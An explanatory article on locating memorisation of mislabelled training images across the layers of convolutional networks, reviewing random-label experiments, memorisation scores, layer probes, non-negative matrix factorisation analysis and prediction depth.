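# Where memorisation sits in the depth of a trained convolutional network

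## Wrong labels, layers and what it means to locate memorisation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "airplane". The classic kind is the convolutional neural network, which passes the picture through a stack of layers. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on many thousands of training pictures. Some of these labels may be wrong, and a large network will usually match those too. It does so by memorisation, which means fitting a training label that the network could not have predicted from the other examples.

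Since about 2018, researchers have run experiments to find where in a network's stack of layers the memorised labels are located. Their answers conflict, partly because "where" covers more than one question.

### From pixels to a class

A colour image is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 numbers.

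A convolutional layer slides a small window across the picture. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by a fixed set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the picture contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Each filter produces its own channel, so a layer may take in three channels and output 200.

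The layer then applies a threshold, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max{0, x}, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. Without it, depth would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Some measures of a layer's behaviour also rely on ReLU outputs never being negative.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, used a network small enough to trace layer by layer. Apart from some cropping and rescaling, it starts with two convolutional layers of 200 filters each. A ReLU and then a pooling step follow each convolutional layer. Pooling shrinks every grid by keeping only the largest number in each neighbourhood. Two dense layers come next, with 384 and 192 units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer. The final linear layer computes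 one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

That last layer can only draw flat boundaries, so the earlier layers must already have done any sorting of the images that a flat boundary can't do. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations, and together they make up that layer's representation of the image. A network with eleven layers produces eleven successive representations of the same image.

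### The random-label experiment

The standard way to force a network to memorise comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result without changing any settings. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", an example from the 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

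A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, matched 100% of the random labels it was trained on but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also matched 100% of its training set, but scored 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception matched 95.20% of random labels.

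This was hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why networks work on new images, which is that training can in effect reach only simple rules. If that were true, the networks should have failed on the random labels during training, but they fitted those labels almost perfectly and failed only on the test. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle.

The experiment is useful for locating memorisation because it removes doubt about what the network memorised. A random label has no relation to its picture and cannot be guessed from the other pictures. A network that reproduces a whole training set of such labels must have memorised them.

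Zhang and colleagues also tried partial noise, replacing each label with probability p by a class drawn uniformly at random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of p, while test error rose towards 90% as p increased. Partial noise is more informative than entirely random labels for questions about layers, because entirely random labels carry no signal about the true class. Each mislabelled image has a true label, which is its correct class, and a given label, which is the one it carried in training. An experimenter can check whether the image's representation at any layer follows the true label or the given one.

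### How many labels are wrong

The noise level p is the share of labels that the experimenter replaces, which may be larger than the share that ends up wrong. If each new label is drawn uniformly from all N classes, it matches the true class with probability 1/N, so the wrong share is p(N − 1)/N. With ten classes, replacing 20% of the labels makes only 18% wrong. With 100 classes the two shares are nearly equal, and with two classes half of the replaced labels are still right.

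Other experimenters always pick a wrong class, so p is the share of labels that are wrong. The table compares the two rules for ten equally common classes.

| Noise level p | Redrawn from all classes: labels wrong | Share of a class's images under each wrong label | Always a wrong class: labels wrong | Share of a class's images under each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% | 20% | 2.2% |
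| 40% | 36% | 4% | 40% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 72% | 8% | 80% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |

Even at p = 80%, the true label is still the most common one among the dogs, with 28% of them keeping it under redrawing and 20% under the always-wrong rule. This is why a network can learn a lot from data whose labels are mostly wrong.

At p = 100% the two rules differ in what a network can learn. Redrawing leaves no pattern to learn, but under the always-wrong rule "dog" is the one label that never appears on a dog, and a network can learn that. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a multilayer perceptron, a network with only dense layers. After training on always-wrong labels it scored 0.5% on test images, far below the 10% expected from guessing,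 because it had learned which answer to avoid. After training on redrawn labels it scored 10.1%. The redrawn labels were also harder to fit. After 200 passes through the data, the network had memorised 86% of them, compared with 96% of the always-wrong labels. So "100% noise" can describe two different tasks, and a figure from one study can't be applied to another until the replacement rule is known.

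### Wrong labels and rare images

Networks also memorise correct labels. Suppose a training set contains a single photograph of a bobsled from an odd angle. Nothing else in the data would lead the network to classify it as a bobsled, so if the network does, it has memorised the label.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this a definition. Train the network many times with example i in the training set S, and many times without it. The memorisation score is the difference in how often the network gives image xᵢ its label yᵢ:

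mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without i]

A typical photograph of a dog has a memorisation score near 0, since the network classifies it correctly whether or not it was trained on that photograph. An unusual photograph of a bobsled scores high. So does an example with a wrong label that the network fits, because no network would produce that label without having seen it in training.

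Retraining for every left-out image would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets. For each image, they compared the accuracy on that image of networks trained with it and networks trained without it. The difference was 0.3 or more for about 32% of ImageNet's training images. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for an equally large random set, so memorising them had helped.

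Feldman explains why memorising rare examples can help. From one example of a rare kind, a learner can't tell whether more of that kind will turn up later. If it ignores all such examples, it will do worse on the kinds that do recur. But when a mislabelled image has many similar, correctly labelled neighbours, memorising the wrong label can only hurt, because the neighbours already indicate the right one. Random relabelling picks images regardless of how typical they are, so it mostly creates cases of this harmful sort. To fit them, the network has to override the evidence from similar images, whereas for the bobsled there was hardly any such evidence.

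The two kinds of memorisation may therefore not sit in the same layers. *APEX* (2026), drawing on earlier work, also notes that atypical but valid images and noisy ones have different learning dynamics. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds no correlation on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, between leave-one-out scores and how accurately a network predicts random labels for the same images. Most experiments on depth use deliberately wrong labels, so their results apply mainly to the memorisation of such labels.

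### Reading a layer with a probe

To find out what an intermediate layer contains, researchers freeze the network, collect that layer's representations, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum for each class, as the network's last layer does. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights and gives an image the most common label among the k training images whose representations are closest to its own.

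Suppose a probe at layer 3 returns "dog" for a dog labelled "airplane", and a probe at layer 11 returns "airplane". The layer 3 probe is correct when scored against true labels, and the layer 11 probe is correct when scored against given labels. Reporting only one of these scores is incomplete, because true-label accuracy can fall without the probe returning the given label. It might return "cat", for example. A network's final output can also match neither label. At 80% label noise, after about 16 of its 200 passes through the data, the network of Baygorrea and Gomes gave 36% of the mislabelled images neither their true nor their given label.

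A probe can itself memorise labels. Feldman and Zhang point out that the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has more than 200,000 weights when it classifies CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. A linear probe of that size, fitted to the given labels and scored on the same images, may score well because the probe has memorised the labels, not because the layer has. Scoring the probe on new images solves this problem for true labels. There is no equally simple fix for given labels, because a new image has no wrong label that the network could have memorised.

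Nearest-neighbour probes need no fitting, but Arpit and colleagues call the method a paradigm of memorisation, because it just looks up answers among stored examples. The search also has to exclude the image being tested. Otherwise the image is its own nearest neighbour, and a one-neighbour probe would return its given label at every depth, including from the raw pixels.

### Three questions inside "where"

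One can ask at which layer a memorised label becomes readable. Probes address this, and they test the representations, without altering the network.

To find which layers' weights the network needs to produce the label, the experimenter has to intervene, for instance by resetting one layer to an earlier state and checking whether the network still outputs the wrong labels.

We can also ask which layers could have stored the label, whether or not they did. Answering this requires new training in which some layers are held fixed and others can change.

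The answers can differ within a single network. For example, layer 3 might add a faint, distinctive mark to the representation of each mislabelled image, layers 4 to 10 might pass the mark along, and layer 11 might turn it into the wrong class. A simple probe might then find the given label only at layer 11, even though resetting either layer 3 or layer 11 would destroy the memorisation. Perhaps layer 6 could have added the mark instead if training had gone differently. Someone who concluded from the probe that "memorisation happens in the last layer" would be right about where the label becomes readable, but wrong about which layers the memorisation depends on and which could have supported it.

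Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything below the last layer, and then trained thousands of new last layers on random 70% subsets. If memorisation happened in the last layer, the network should have misclassified memorised images when they were left out of that layer's training. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained each time. The frozen layers had been trained on every image and already placed the memorised ones near others of their class, so the labels were readable before the last layer. The experiment doesn't identify which of the frozen layers were responsible, and it used the dataset's own labels, most of them correct, rather than deliberately scrambled ones.

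### Depth and training time

When memorisation happens during training is easy to confuse with where it happens in the network's depth, especially since the literature uses "phase" for both. It is clearer to call a period of training a "stage" and keep "phase" for a run of consecutive layers that behave alike, as in the 2018 division of an 11-layer network into feature extraction, memorisation and clustering.

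Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. Early in training, the network predicted the true label for many of the mislabelled images, but it later switched to predicting the wrong labels they had been given.

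Baygorrea and Gomes measured the switch from true to wrong labels, using the always-wrong rule. After five epochs (passes through the training data), their network predicted the true label for 96.3%, 95.7%, 93.8% and 82.8% of the mislabelled images at noise levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and matched at most 3% of the wrong labels. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by epochs 18 to 23, and between 96% and 98% by epoch 200. At 40% noise, test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%.

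Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that a simple convolutional network must behave this way under certain conditions. In their model each example has two patches, one carrying a signal fixed by its true class and the other carrying random noise unique to that example. Because most labels are correct, the weights at first grow faster along the shared signal than along any one noise patch. By the end of this stage the network assigns every example, including the mislabelled ones, to its true class. The correctly labelled examples then produce little error and have little effect on the weight updates, but the mislabelled ones still produce a lot, so the network goes on to fit a constant fraction of the wrong labels using their noise patches. A deeper network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped behaved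 the same way.

None of this places memorisation in late layers, because early learning followed by memorisation can arise without a stack of layers. The network in the proof has two layers, and only the first is trained. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

In deeper networks the timing doesn't consistently follow depth either. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared each layer of an 18-layer residual network with itself at different epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Shifts in the representations coincided with the stages of training in only some layers, including the first convolution and the fourth (and last) block.

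## An 11-layer network divided into three phases

In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) trained copies of an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the labels randomised. After training was complete, they compared the layers and divided them into three phases by depth. They concluded that the first six layers extract features, the next four memorise, and the eleventh groups images of the same class together. Copies trained only on random labels did not fit this scheme.

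Collins and colleagues used single-class batches rather than probes. They passed 50 images of one class through the network together and measured how much each layer's response varied across them. They reason that training should bring images with the same label together and push different classes apart. Deep in a network that has learned what dogs look like, 50 images of dogs should produce similar activations. If the network has instead learned the 50 labels one image at a time, the activations should stay varied even in deep layers. They take this variation as evidence of memorisation.

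### Which channels switch on

For any single image, a ReLU layer sets channels with a negative sum to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the filters behind the zeroed channels were deleted, the layer would give the same output for that image without any thresholding.

The same deletion works for a whole batch if all its images switch on the same channels. Let X hold one row of inputs per image, and let W hold the layer's weights. The activation matrix is

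A = max(XW, 0)

Now suppose every image has the same mask m, a list with a 1 for each active channel and a 0 for each silent one. Then

A = XW diag(m)

where multiplying by diag(m) sets the silent channels to zero. The max has gone from the formula, so the layer is linear on this batch. When the images have different masks, no single deletion works for all of them, and the layer is non-linear on the batch.

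Stacking the masks gives a table of ones and zeros called the support of A, with a row per image and a column per channel. Collins and colleagues measure how complicated the support is by its rectangle cover number. A rectangle is a set of images and a set of channels such that every image in the first set activates every channel in the second. Its rows and columns need not be adjacent. The rectangle cover number is the smallest number of rectangles needed to cover all the ones, with overlaps allowed.

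Collins and colleagues compare this to fitting the layer with switches that each control a group of channels. One switch is enough if all the masks are identical, but in the worst case every channel needs its own. They draw three example supports, with cover numbers of 1, 3 and 8, and label them linear, approximately linear and highly non-linear.

### Four dogs and four channels

A small made-up example shows how the rectangles relate to the quantity that gives the method its name, the non-negative rank. Suppose four images of dogs produce these activations in two different layers, each with four channels:

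| Image | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog 2 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog 3 | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Dog 4 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

In layer A, all four dogs activate only the first two channels, so one rectangle covers every non-zero entry. The rows are 1, 2, 3 and 1 times the same pattern, (2, 1, 0, 0). Layer A therefore has a non-negative rank of 1, where non-negative rank is the smallest number of non-negative patterns whose non-negative combinations reproduce a matrix exactly.

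In layer B, no two dogs share more than one active channel, so no rectangle can cover more than two ones. Covering all eight ones therefore takes at least four rectangles. Four are enough because each dog's row can be its own rectangle, so the rectangle cover number is 4.

The non-negative rank of layer B is also 4. Each pattern, multiplied by the amounts in which the dogs use it, fills in a rectangle of positive numbers. Nothing is ever subtracted, so a pattern can't put a positive number where the matrix has a zero and rely on another pattern to cancel it. The patterns' rectangles therefore cover the support, and there can't be fewer patterns than the rectangle cover number:

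rc(supp(A)) ≤ rank₊(A)

Ordinary rank, which allows subtraction, is lower for layer B. Dog 4's row equals dog 2's plus dog 3's minus dog 1's, so three patterns are enough to reproduce the layer.

The inequality runs only one way, which weakens the interpretation of the measure. In a layer C where the four dogs produce (4, 1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 4), every dog activates every channel, so the rectangle cover number is 1 and the layer is perfectly linear on these images. But no row is a linear combination of the others, so the non-negative rank is 4. A high non-negative rank can come from images that activate different channels or from images that activate the same channels in different proportions. Collins and colleagues read a high rank as a sign of non-linearity, which doesn't follow from the inequality. It does show that the layer's responses to the batch are varied,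 which is mostly enough for the argument about memorisation.

Collins's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2019), later tied non-negative rank to memorisation more formally, by using it to set an upper bound on the amount of memorisation. This too works in one direction, because a low rank limits how much the network can have memorised but a high rank doesn't establish that it has memorised anything.

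### From patterns to an accuracy curve

Nobody knows a fast way to compute the rectangle cover number or the non-negative rank of a large matrix. Exact values would also mislead, because real activations are noisy and even a tiny positive number becomes a 1 in the support. Collins and colleagues therefore choose a number k instead, compress the layer's activations to k patterns, and measure how well the network still classifies.

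The compression method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It looks for two non-negative matrices, U with k columns and V with k rows, that make the squared error

‖A − UV‖²

as small as possible. Each row of V is a pattern across the channels. Each row of U lists how much of each pattern one row of A contains. Practical algorithms find a good factorisation, with no guarantee that it is the best one.

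In a convolutional layer every channel is a grid, so each image contributes one row for each grid position. At conv4_1, the ninth of the eleven convolutions, the grid is 4 by 4. A batch of 50 images gives 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 rows and the layer has 512 channels, so A is an 800 × 512 matrix with 409,600 entries. With k = 10, U and V together have only 13,120 entries. U describes where things appear in the images and V describes what kinds of thing they are, which Collins and Süsstrunk call "where" and "what" in *Deep Feature Factorization for Content-Based Image Retrieval and Localization*.

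The experimenters then replace the original activations with the product UV and run the remaining layers as usual. In the toy layer B, the best approximation with k = 1 gives every dog an activation of 0.5 in every channel, so the later layers receive four identical inputs and must give all four the same answer. That may do no harm if the answer should be "dog" every time, but if the network has memorised dog 3 as an "airplane", at least one answer will now be wrong.

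Repeating this for a range of k gives a curve of accuracy against k. The fewer patterns it takes to restore the network's accuracy, the earlier the curve rises and the larger the area under it. Collins and colleagues use this area to summarise each layer in a single number, with a small area indicating a high non-negative rank.

The procedure limits what we can infer about a single layer in two ways. Accuracy is measured at the network's output, so the curve depends both on how compressible the layer is and on how much the compression error affects the layers above it. Also, each position in each image has its own row, so the arrangement of patterns within an image doesn't matter. If 50 images consist of the same five patterns in 50 different layouts, five patterns are enough to reproduce them all. A low non-negative rank therefore shows that the images share patterns, but not that their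 representations have contracted to one point.

### The shared curves and where they part

For the layer-by-layer experiment, Collins and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights at each of six levels of label noise, 60 networks in all. The levels ranged from p = 0, the unmodified dataset, to p = 1, which they call fully random labels. They added noise using the procedure of Zhang and colleagues. Their description of p = 1 suggests that they redrew labels from all ten classes rather than always choosing a wrong one. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training labels.

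They then took ten batches of 50 images, one batch per class, and compressed one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. The table lists each layer, the size of its activation matrix (calculated from the published architecture), and the phase Collins and colleagues assigned it to in networks with p below 1.

| Layers | Channels | Grid | Matrix for 50 images | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1, conv1_2 | 64 | 32 × 32 | 51,200 × 64 | Feature extraction |
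| conv2_1 to conv2_3 | 128 | 16 × 16 | 12,800 × 128 | Feature extraction |
| conv3_1 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 3,200 × 256 | Feature extraction |
| conv3_2, conv3_3 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 3,200 × 256 | Memorisation |
| conv4_1, conv4_2 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 800 × 512 | Memorisation |
| conv4_3 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 800 × 512 | Clustering |

A final linear layer, which they left out of the analysis, turns the output of conv4_3 into ten class scores.

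Up to conv3_1, the area under the curve followed a similar course at every noise level below 1. The networks differed only in their training labels, so Collins and colleagues inferred that these layers extract generic features common to all the networks. In the next four layers, up to conv4_2, networks trained on noisier labels had smaller areas. For instance, compressing conv4_1 to a given number of patterns did more damage to a network that had memorised more. This is the evidence for placing memorisation in these four layers. At conv4_3, images of the same class came together, which the researchers connect with every network fitting its training labels perfectly.

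The networks trained with p = 1 behaved differently even at conv2_1, an early layer. Collins and colleagues describe the whole process as shifted towards the input. They don't explain the shift, but later experiments on entirely random labels provide more evidence about its cause. One relevant difference is that at any p below 1 the true label is still the most common one in each class, so features that distinguish dogs from airplanes help the network fit its training labels, whereas they don't help when the labels are fully random.

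The phase boundaries come from a plot of average areas for one architecture. Collins and colleagues set no numerical threshold for when two noise levels count as similar or different. They tested other networks too, but analysed only the CIFAR-10 network layer by layer, so it is unclear whether the change after the sixth layer depends on the number of layers, their width or the dataset. The change in matrix size also makes it risky to compare areas between blocks. The memorisation phase is based on comparisons between noise levels at the same layer, which don't have this problem.

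### Other ways to damage a layer

If it matters that the patterns are non-negative, NMF should separate memorising networks from others better than compression methods that allow negative values. Collins and colleagues compared NMF with two alternatives on the CIFAR-10 networks, this time compressing the last three convolutions in sequence.

Principal component analysis (PCA) minimises the same squared error but allows negative numbers in its factors. It can therefore get at least as close to the original matrix for the same k, just as three patterns were enough for layer B once subtraction was allowed. PCA is better at compressing but worse at detecting memorisation, because even heavily memorising networks recovered good accuracy with few components, which left a smaller gap between noise levels.

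Random ablation is a cruder method. The experimenter picks some of a layer's channels at random, without regard to what the 50 images in the batch have in common, sets them to zero for every image and measures the remaining accuracy. Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and colleagues had used this method in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) and found that networks that generalise well tolerate it better. Using label noise, Collins and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised more lost accuracy sooner, although the noise levels were harder to tell apart than with NMF.

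The ordering reverses if the experimenter removes important directions instead of random channels. Collins and colleagues subtracted the k-pattern approximation from the activations and passed on only the remainder, A − UV. They report in the text that the networks without added label noise were now the most vulnerable. (The figure's heading states the opposite, but its caption agrees with the text.) A network that represents a class with a few shared patterns has little left once those are removed. Memorising networks are therefore not always more fragile, and anyone using ablation to test for memorisation has to specify what to ablate.

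NMF was also sensitive to label noise in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and in two convolutional networks, one trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and one on Urban Sounds (audio recordings). On the two image datasets, Collins and colleagues also compressed batches that mixed several classes, and these needed more patterns than single-class batches.

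### Networks trained on correct labels

Collins and colleagues also tested whether the measure works without artificial label noise. They trained 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers on the original labels, varying the batch size, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the optimiser. For each network they compared the area under the curve for the final block with its error on test images. The correlation was −0.82 for NMF, so networks that tolerated more compression tended to make fewer test errors. Random ablation gave −0.61. The paper prints the PCA figure as "-.064", apparently a misprint for −0.64, since it ranks PCA between the other two.

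Based on the squared correlations, the NMF area accounts for about 67% of the variation in test error, compared with 41% for PCA (on the corrected figure) and 37% for random ablation. This is good evidence that NMF detects something related to generalisation in the last block. It isn't evidence about which layers memorise, because the researchers compressed the same three layers in every network.

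They also followed the measure during training, to see whether it could be used to decide when to stop training. They trained networks on the original labels for 10,000 batches of 100 images, or 20 epochs, and recorded the test error every half epoch, which began to rise after about the fifth epoch. In the three runs they show, the area under the NMF curve peaked at almost the same time as the test loss reached its minimum. The match may be less exact than it looks, since they smoothed the curves with a radius of two epochs, which is a lot in a run of 20. If the match held up over more runs, a peak in the NMF area would be useful for early stopping.

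Finally, they tested VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained on ImageNet and known to generalise well, using 50 training images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. Compressing the three deepest convolutions to a few patterns raised accuracy on single-class batches above normal, but the gain disappeared as k increased. Mixed-class batches needed a large k just to reach normal accuracy.

Collins and colleagues call the improvement denoising. A likely mechanism is that compression makes the images in a batch more alike. If the network would normally mistake one dog for a wolf, but the other 49 images are dogs it recognises, compression pulls that image towards the rest. The batch therefore provides information about the correct class that the network doesn't have when it classifies a single image.

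In VGG-19, the area under the curve for a class also correlated at 0.78 with test accuracy on that class. Some of this correlation would arise without any link to compression. If the network is less accurate on a class even for training images, that class has a lower accuracy curve at every k, and so a smaller area, and its test accuracy will probably be lower too.

### Fifty images of which class?

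When some training labels are wrong, "one batch per class" could mean 50 images that all show dogs or 50 images that all carry the label "dog". Collins and colleagues don't specify which they used, and the meaning of the memorisation phase depends on it.

For example, if p = 80% and labels are redrawn from all ten classes, a batch of 50 images labelled "dog" would contain on average 14 dogs and four images from each of the other nine classes. A batch of 50 real dogs would contain on average 14 labelled "dog" and four with each of the nine wrong labels.

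The paper's reasoning suggests that the batches were grouped by given label. It describes training as clustering images with similar output labels, and connects the clustering at conv4_3 with perfect training accuracy. If the batches had consisted of images that really showed dogs, a network that fitted its labels would have had to split each batch into as many as ten groups by the last layer, so the dogs would not have clustered together in the noisy networks.

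But grouping by given label allows another explanation for the memorisation phase. Layer conv4_1 may sort images mainly by their true class and keep just enough detail about each one for later layers to pick out the mislabelled images. In a network trained on correct labels, all 50 images in the "dog" batch are dogs, and conv4_1 would represent them with a few shared patterns. In the 80% network, the "dog" batch also includes ships, frogs and trucks, so a layer that sorts by true class would need many more patterns. The non-negative rank would then rise with the noise level, as reported, even though the layer had not begun to group images by their given labels. The curves at the early layers could still coincide, because edges and patches of colour appear in images of every class.

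On this reading, the four "memorisation" layers might be layers that have not yet switched to the given labels. This is plausible because later experiments find true-class structure in the hidden layers of networks trained on noisy labels. The results on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN also show that mixing classes raises the rank by itself. A fair comparison would take the network trained on correct labels, give it batches with the same mixture of true classes as the noisy batches, and check how much of the gap at conv4_1 remains.

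Grouping by true label would avoid this problem. If a batch of 50 real dog images had a higher rank in a noisier network, ships and frogs in the batch couldn't be the cause, and the wrong labels would be the natural explanation. The clustering phase would then be the hard one to explain.

### Whether the early layers are really the same

The claim that all the networks share a feature extraction phase rests on similar areas under the curve, but two layers with quite different filters can have the same area. For example, if one network's filters responded to textures and another's to outlines, both might need 30 patterns to describe a batch of dogs. To show that the features are shared, an experimenter would have to compare the filters or their activations directly, or exchange the layers between networks and check that both still work.

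Separate work gives some reason to expect networks trained with and without label noise to learn similar features early in training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson tracked the first-layer weights of two-layer networks during training. Early on, label noise slowed the growth of these weights but left their directions largely unchanged, so the filters detected much the same patterns as they would have without noise. Later, the clean and noisy examples began to have competing effects on the weights, changing both their size and their direction. Collins and colleagues studied networks trained long enough to fit every wrong label, by which point such differences could have appeared. Results from a two-layer network are also a limited guide to the first six layers of an 11-layer network.

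### A layer without a ReLU

The clustering phase consists only of conv4_3, the one convolution in the CIFAR-10 network that the paper's architecture table lists without a ReLU. The table also lists no ReLU after the last convolution of the SVHN network, so the omission may not be a mistake.

Without a ReLU, the layer's activations can be negative. The argument linking non-negative rank to the pattern of active channels then doesn't apply, and no product of non-negative matrices can reproduce a matrix with negative entries. Collins and colleagues may have set the negative values to zero before the factorisation, but they don't describe doing so. The drop in complexity between conv4_2 and conv4_3 could therefore be partly due to a change in the kind of activations measured. The comparison of NMF with PCA and random ablation also included this layer, as did the correlations for the 96 networks.

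If the table is correct, though, it supports the idea that memorisation is well advanced by conv4_2. A convolution without a threshold is a weighted sum, and so is the classification layer that follows it, so together they form one weighted sum of the conv4_2 activations, assuming that no unlisted operation, such as max pooling, comes between them. Every network fitted its training labels perfectly, so a linear classifier would then be able to recover all the given labels from conv4_2, including the wrong ones.

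The last two layers could still have done part of the memorising, because a linear classifier on conv4_2 is large enough to memorise many labels by itself. Each image has 4 × 4 × 512 = 8,192 activations at that layer, so a classifier with ten classes has 81,920 weights.

Compression alters the activations, but it can't show how the work is divided, because it disturbs correct and wrong labels together and Collins and colleagues report a single accuracy for both. If accuracy at p = 40% fell from 100% to about 64%, for example, the network might have lost all its wrong labels and kept all the correct ones, or it might have lost about a third of each. Scoring the mislabelled images separately would distinguish these cases, but it still wouldn't show which layers' weights the wrong labels depend on, because Collins and colleagues didn't change any weights.

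## Prediction depth: the layer at which an image's label is settled

Collins and colleagues measured a single accuracy for each batch, which combines results for correctly and wrongly labelled images. A probe at each layer instead gives a separate answer for every image. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) reduced those answers to one number per image, the prediction depth. This is the earliest layer at which a nearest-neighbour probe agrees with the network's final answer and continues to agree at every later layer. They found that predictions for wrongly labelled images settle in late layers, which helped spread the view that memorisation happens in a network's last layers.

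### Thirty votes at every layer

Number the probes from 0, at the raw pixels, up to the last one, at the softmax output. Each probe uses 30 neighbours, and f_l(x) is the label that the probe at depth l returns for image x. If ŷ(x) is the network's final answer, the prediction depth is

PD(x) = min{ l : f_j(x) = ŷ(x) for every j ≥ l }

Prediction depth compares the probes' predictions with the network's answer, which may not be the true label. When the network has fitted a mislabelled training image, its answer is the given label, so the prediction depth is the layer from which that label wins every vote. For fewer than 1 image in 10,000, the softmax probe disagreed with the network, so the image had no prediction depth.

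In a hypothetical network with seven probes, an image of a dog is labelled "airplane", and the network classifies it as an airplane. The other votes are spread over eight classes, none of which gets more than five.

| Probe | "Airplane" votes | "Dog" votes | Other votes | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 11 | 6 | 13 | airplane |
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 11 | dog |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 9 | dog |
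| 3 | 2 | 21 | 7 | dog |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 7 | dog |
| 5 | 17 | 9 | 4 | airplane |
| 6 (softmax) | 30 | 0 | 0 | airplane |

The prediction depth is 5. The pixel probe also returns "airplane", perhaps because the dog stands against a blue sky, but that early agreement doesn't count because it doesn't last. Prediction depth also depends only on which label wins, so it doesn't reflect the rise in "airplane" votes from 2 to 9 at layer 4, where another label still wins.

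### Where mislabelled images settle

Baldock and colleagues used ResNet18, a multilayer perceptron with seven hidden layers, and VGG16 reduced to its 13 convolutional layers and a softmax output. They trained 250 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN), each on a random 90% of the training data. With the datasets' original labels, average prediction depth in ResNet18 was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches how hard the tasks look. In the examples they show, images whose predictions settled only at the softmax were mislabelled or visually confusing.

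To test the effect of deliberate label noise, they trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 five times with 40% of the labels randomised. They probably redrew these labels from all ten classes, which would make 36% of all labels wrong. They then scored the probes on the mislabelled images against both the true labels and the given ones. Probes in the earlier layers assigned these images to their true class, a pattern that later studies use to recover true labels. Closer to the output, accuracy rose on the given labels and fell on the true ones. A similar switch from true to wrong labels occurs during training.

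Baldock and colleagues plot the crossover but don't report the numerical accuracies or an average prediction depth for the mislabelled images. They also tried only one noise level, so the experiment can't show whether the crossover moves when more labels are wrong.

Some of the lateness comes from the probe itself. Suppose a layer sorts images by true class, so that all 30 neighbours of the mislabelled dog are dogs. With 40% of labels redrawn, 64% of dogs still carry the label "dog" and 4% carry "airplane", so the expected vote is about 19 for "dog" and 1 for "airplane". If the probe counts the image as its own neighbour, "airplane" gains only one more vote. For "airplane" to win, the network has to move the image away from the dogs and in among images labelled "airplane", and the probe misses any smaller change.

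Prediction depth depends on how flexible the probe is. When Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, a linear classifier, it separated the whole CIFAR-10 training set after VGG16's first convolution. That layer produces 65,536 activations per image, more than the number of training images, so the probe could memorise the labels by itself. Such a probe would put the prediction depth of nearly every training image at layer 1, including mislabelled ones. A nearest-neighbour probe avoids this, but it detects a label only once the network has grouped the image with others that have the same label.

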